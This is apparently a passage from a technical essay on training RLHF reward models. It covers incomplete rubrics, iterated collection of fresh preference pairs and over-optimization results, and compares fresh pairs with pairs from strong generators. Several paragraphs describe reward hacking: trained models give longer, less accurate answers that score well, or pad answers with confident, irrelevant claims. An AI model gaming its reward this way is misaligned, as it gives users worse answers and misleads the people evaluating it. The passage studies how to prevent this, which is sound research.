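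A better verifier can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, so adding claims raises the score, which favors long answers.

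### Collecting fresh pairs as the language model improves

The older remedy is to collect new pairs from the language model as it improves, as Anthropic did for the later parts of HH-RLHF in 2022 and Meta did for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Anthropic's researchers blamed their reward models' unreliability on having too few high-scoring answers in the training data.

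Wolf and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled them in place of humans. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used it for reinforcement learning. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round, but gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

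Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, but by the last round it also gave the reward model four times as much data. A mixed sample of constant size did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone. The newest pairs alone did much better than the same number of pairs from the first round. Both fresh answers and more data therefore helped.

The researchers also found that restarting from the original language model each round was the most reliable approach. When they continued training from the previous round's model, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization.

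Pukdee and colleagues' formula suggests why fresh pairs should help with ranking. Suppose quality is normally distributed and two answers are 2 and 3 standard deviations above the starting model's average. A reward model trained on best-of-five pairs from the starting model gives the better answer only a 52% chance of winning. Fresh pairs increase that chance to 65% if training has raised the generator's average by one standard deviation, and to 89% if training has raised it by two.

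Labels are the main cost, and several methods try to avoid it:

- *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts an existing reward model to the newest responses during training. The language model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts, though an adaptation that makes new answers look like old ones could also hide what is better about them.
- Where software can check the final answer, new labels cost almost nothing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which uses such checks to update the reward model on the language model's latest attempts.
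- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) updates written criteria instead. A language model compares high- and low-scoring answers from training and describes flaws that the reward model is rewarding, which then become penalties.

### Fresh pairs or pairs from several strong generators

A developer could instead use the pooled design described earlier, collecting same-generator pairs from several strong models at the start. Fresh pairs pooled over rounds are also same-generator pairs, because one version of the language model writes both answers in each pair.

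Strong generators provide excellent answers from the start. If a strong model's average is two standard deviations above the starting model's, only about one in 44 of the starting model's answers is as good as the strong model's typical one. Best-of-five pairs from the strong model give the 89% figure without earlier rounds of training. However, they require a judge who can rank two excellent answers, and the answers in a pair may differ little in quality.

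Fresh pairs have the advantage of including answers that result from the reward model's own errors. If the language model learns to fill its answers with confident but irrelevant claims, the next round of pairs will contain those answers, and labelers can reject them. Pairs collected in advance from outside models can't include tricks that the language model hasn't yet learned.

Neither kind of pair directly corrects a reward model's tendency to mark down unfamiliar text, because neither compares answers from different sources. Fresh pairs partly avoid the problem, because the answers to be scored come from the same model as the latest pairs. A reward model trained on pairs from several strong generators still has to apply what it learned to the language model's own style. Training on many styles should help, but the appendix experiment with Gemini's pairs gives reason for caution.

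That experiment is the closest evidence, and it used only one strong generator and one round of the language model's own answers. A fair comparison would train three reward models on 10,000 labels each. The first would use two rounds of fresh pairs, the second would use pairs from five strong generators, and the third would use half of each. All three would then rank pairs from a strong generator absent from their training data, and score its best answers against ordinary ones from the language model being trained.
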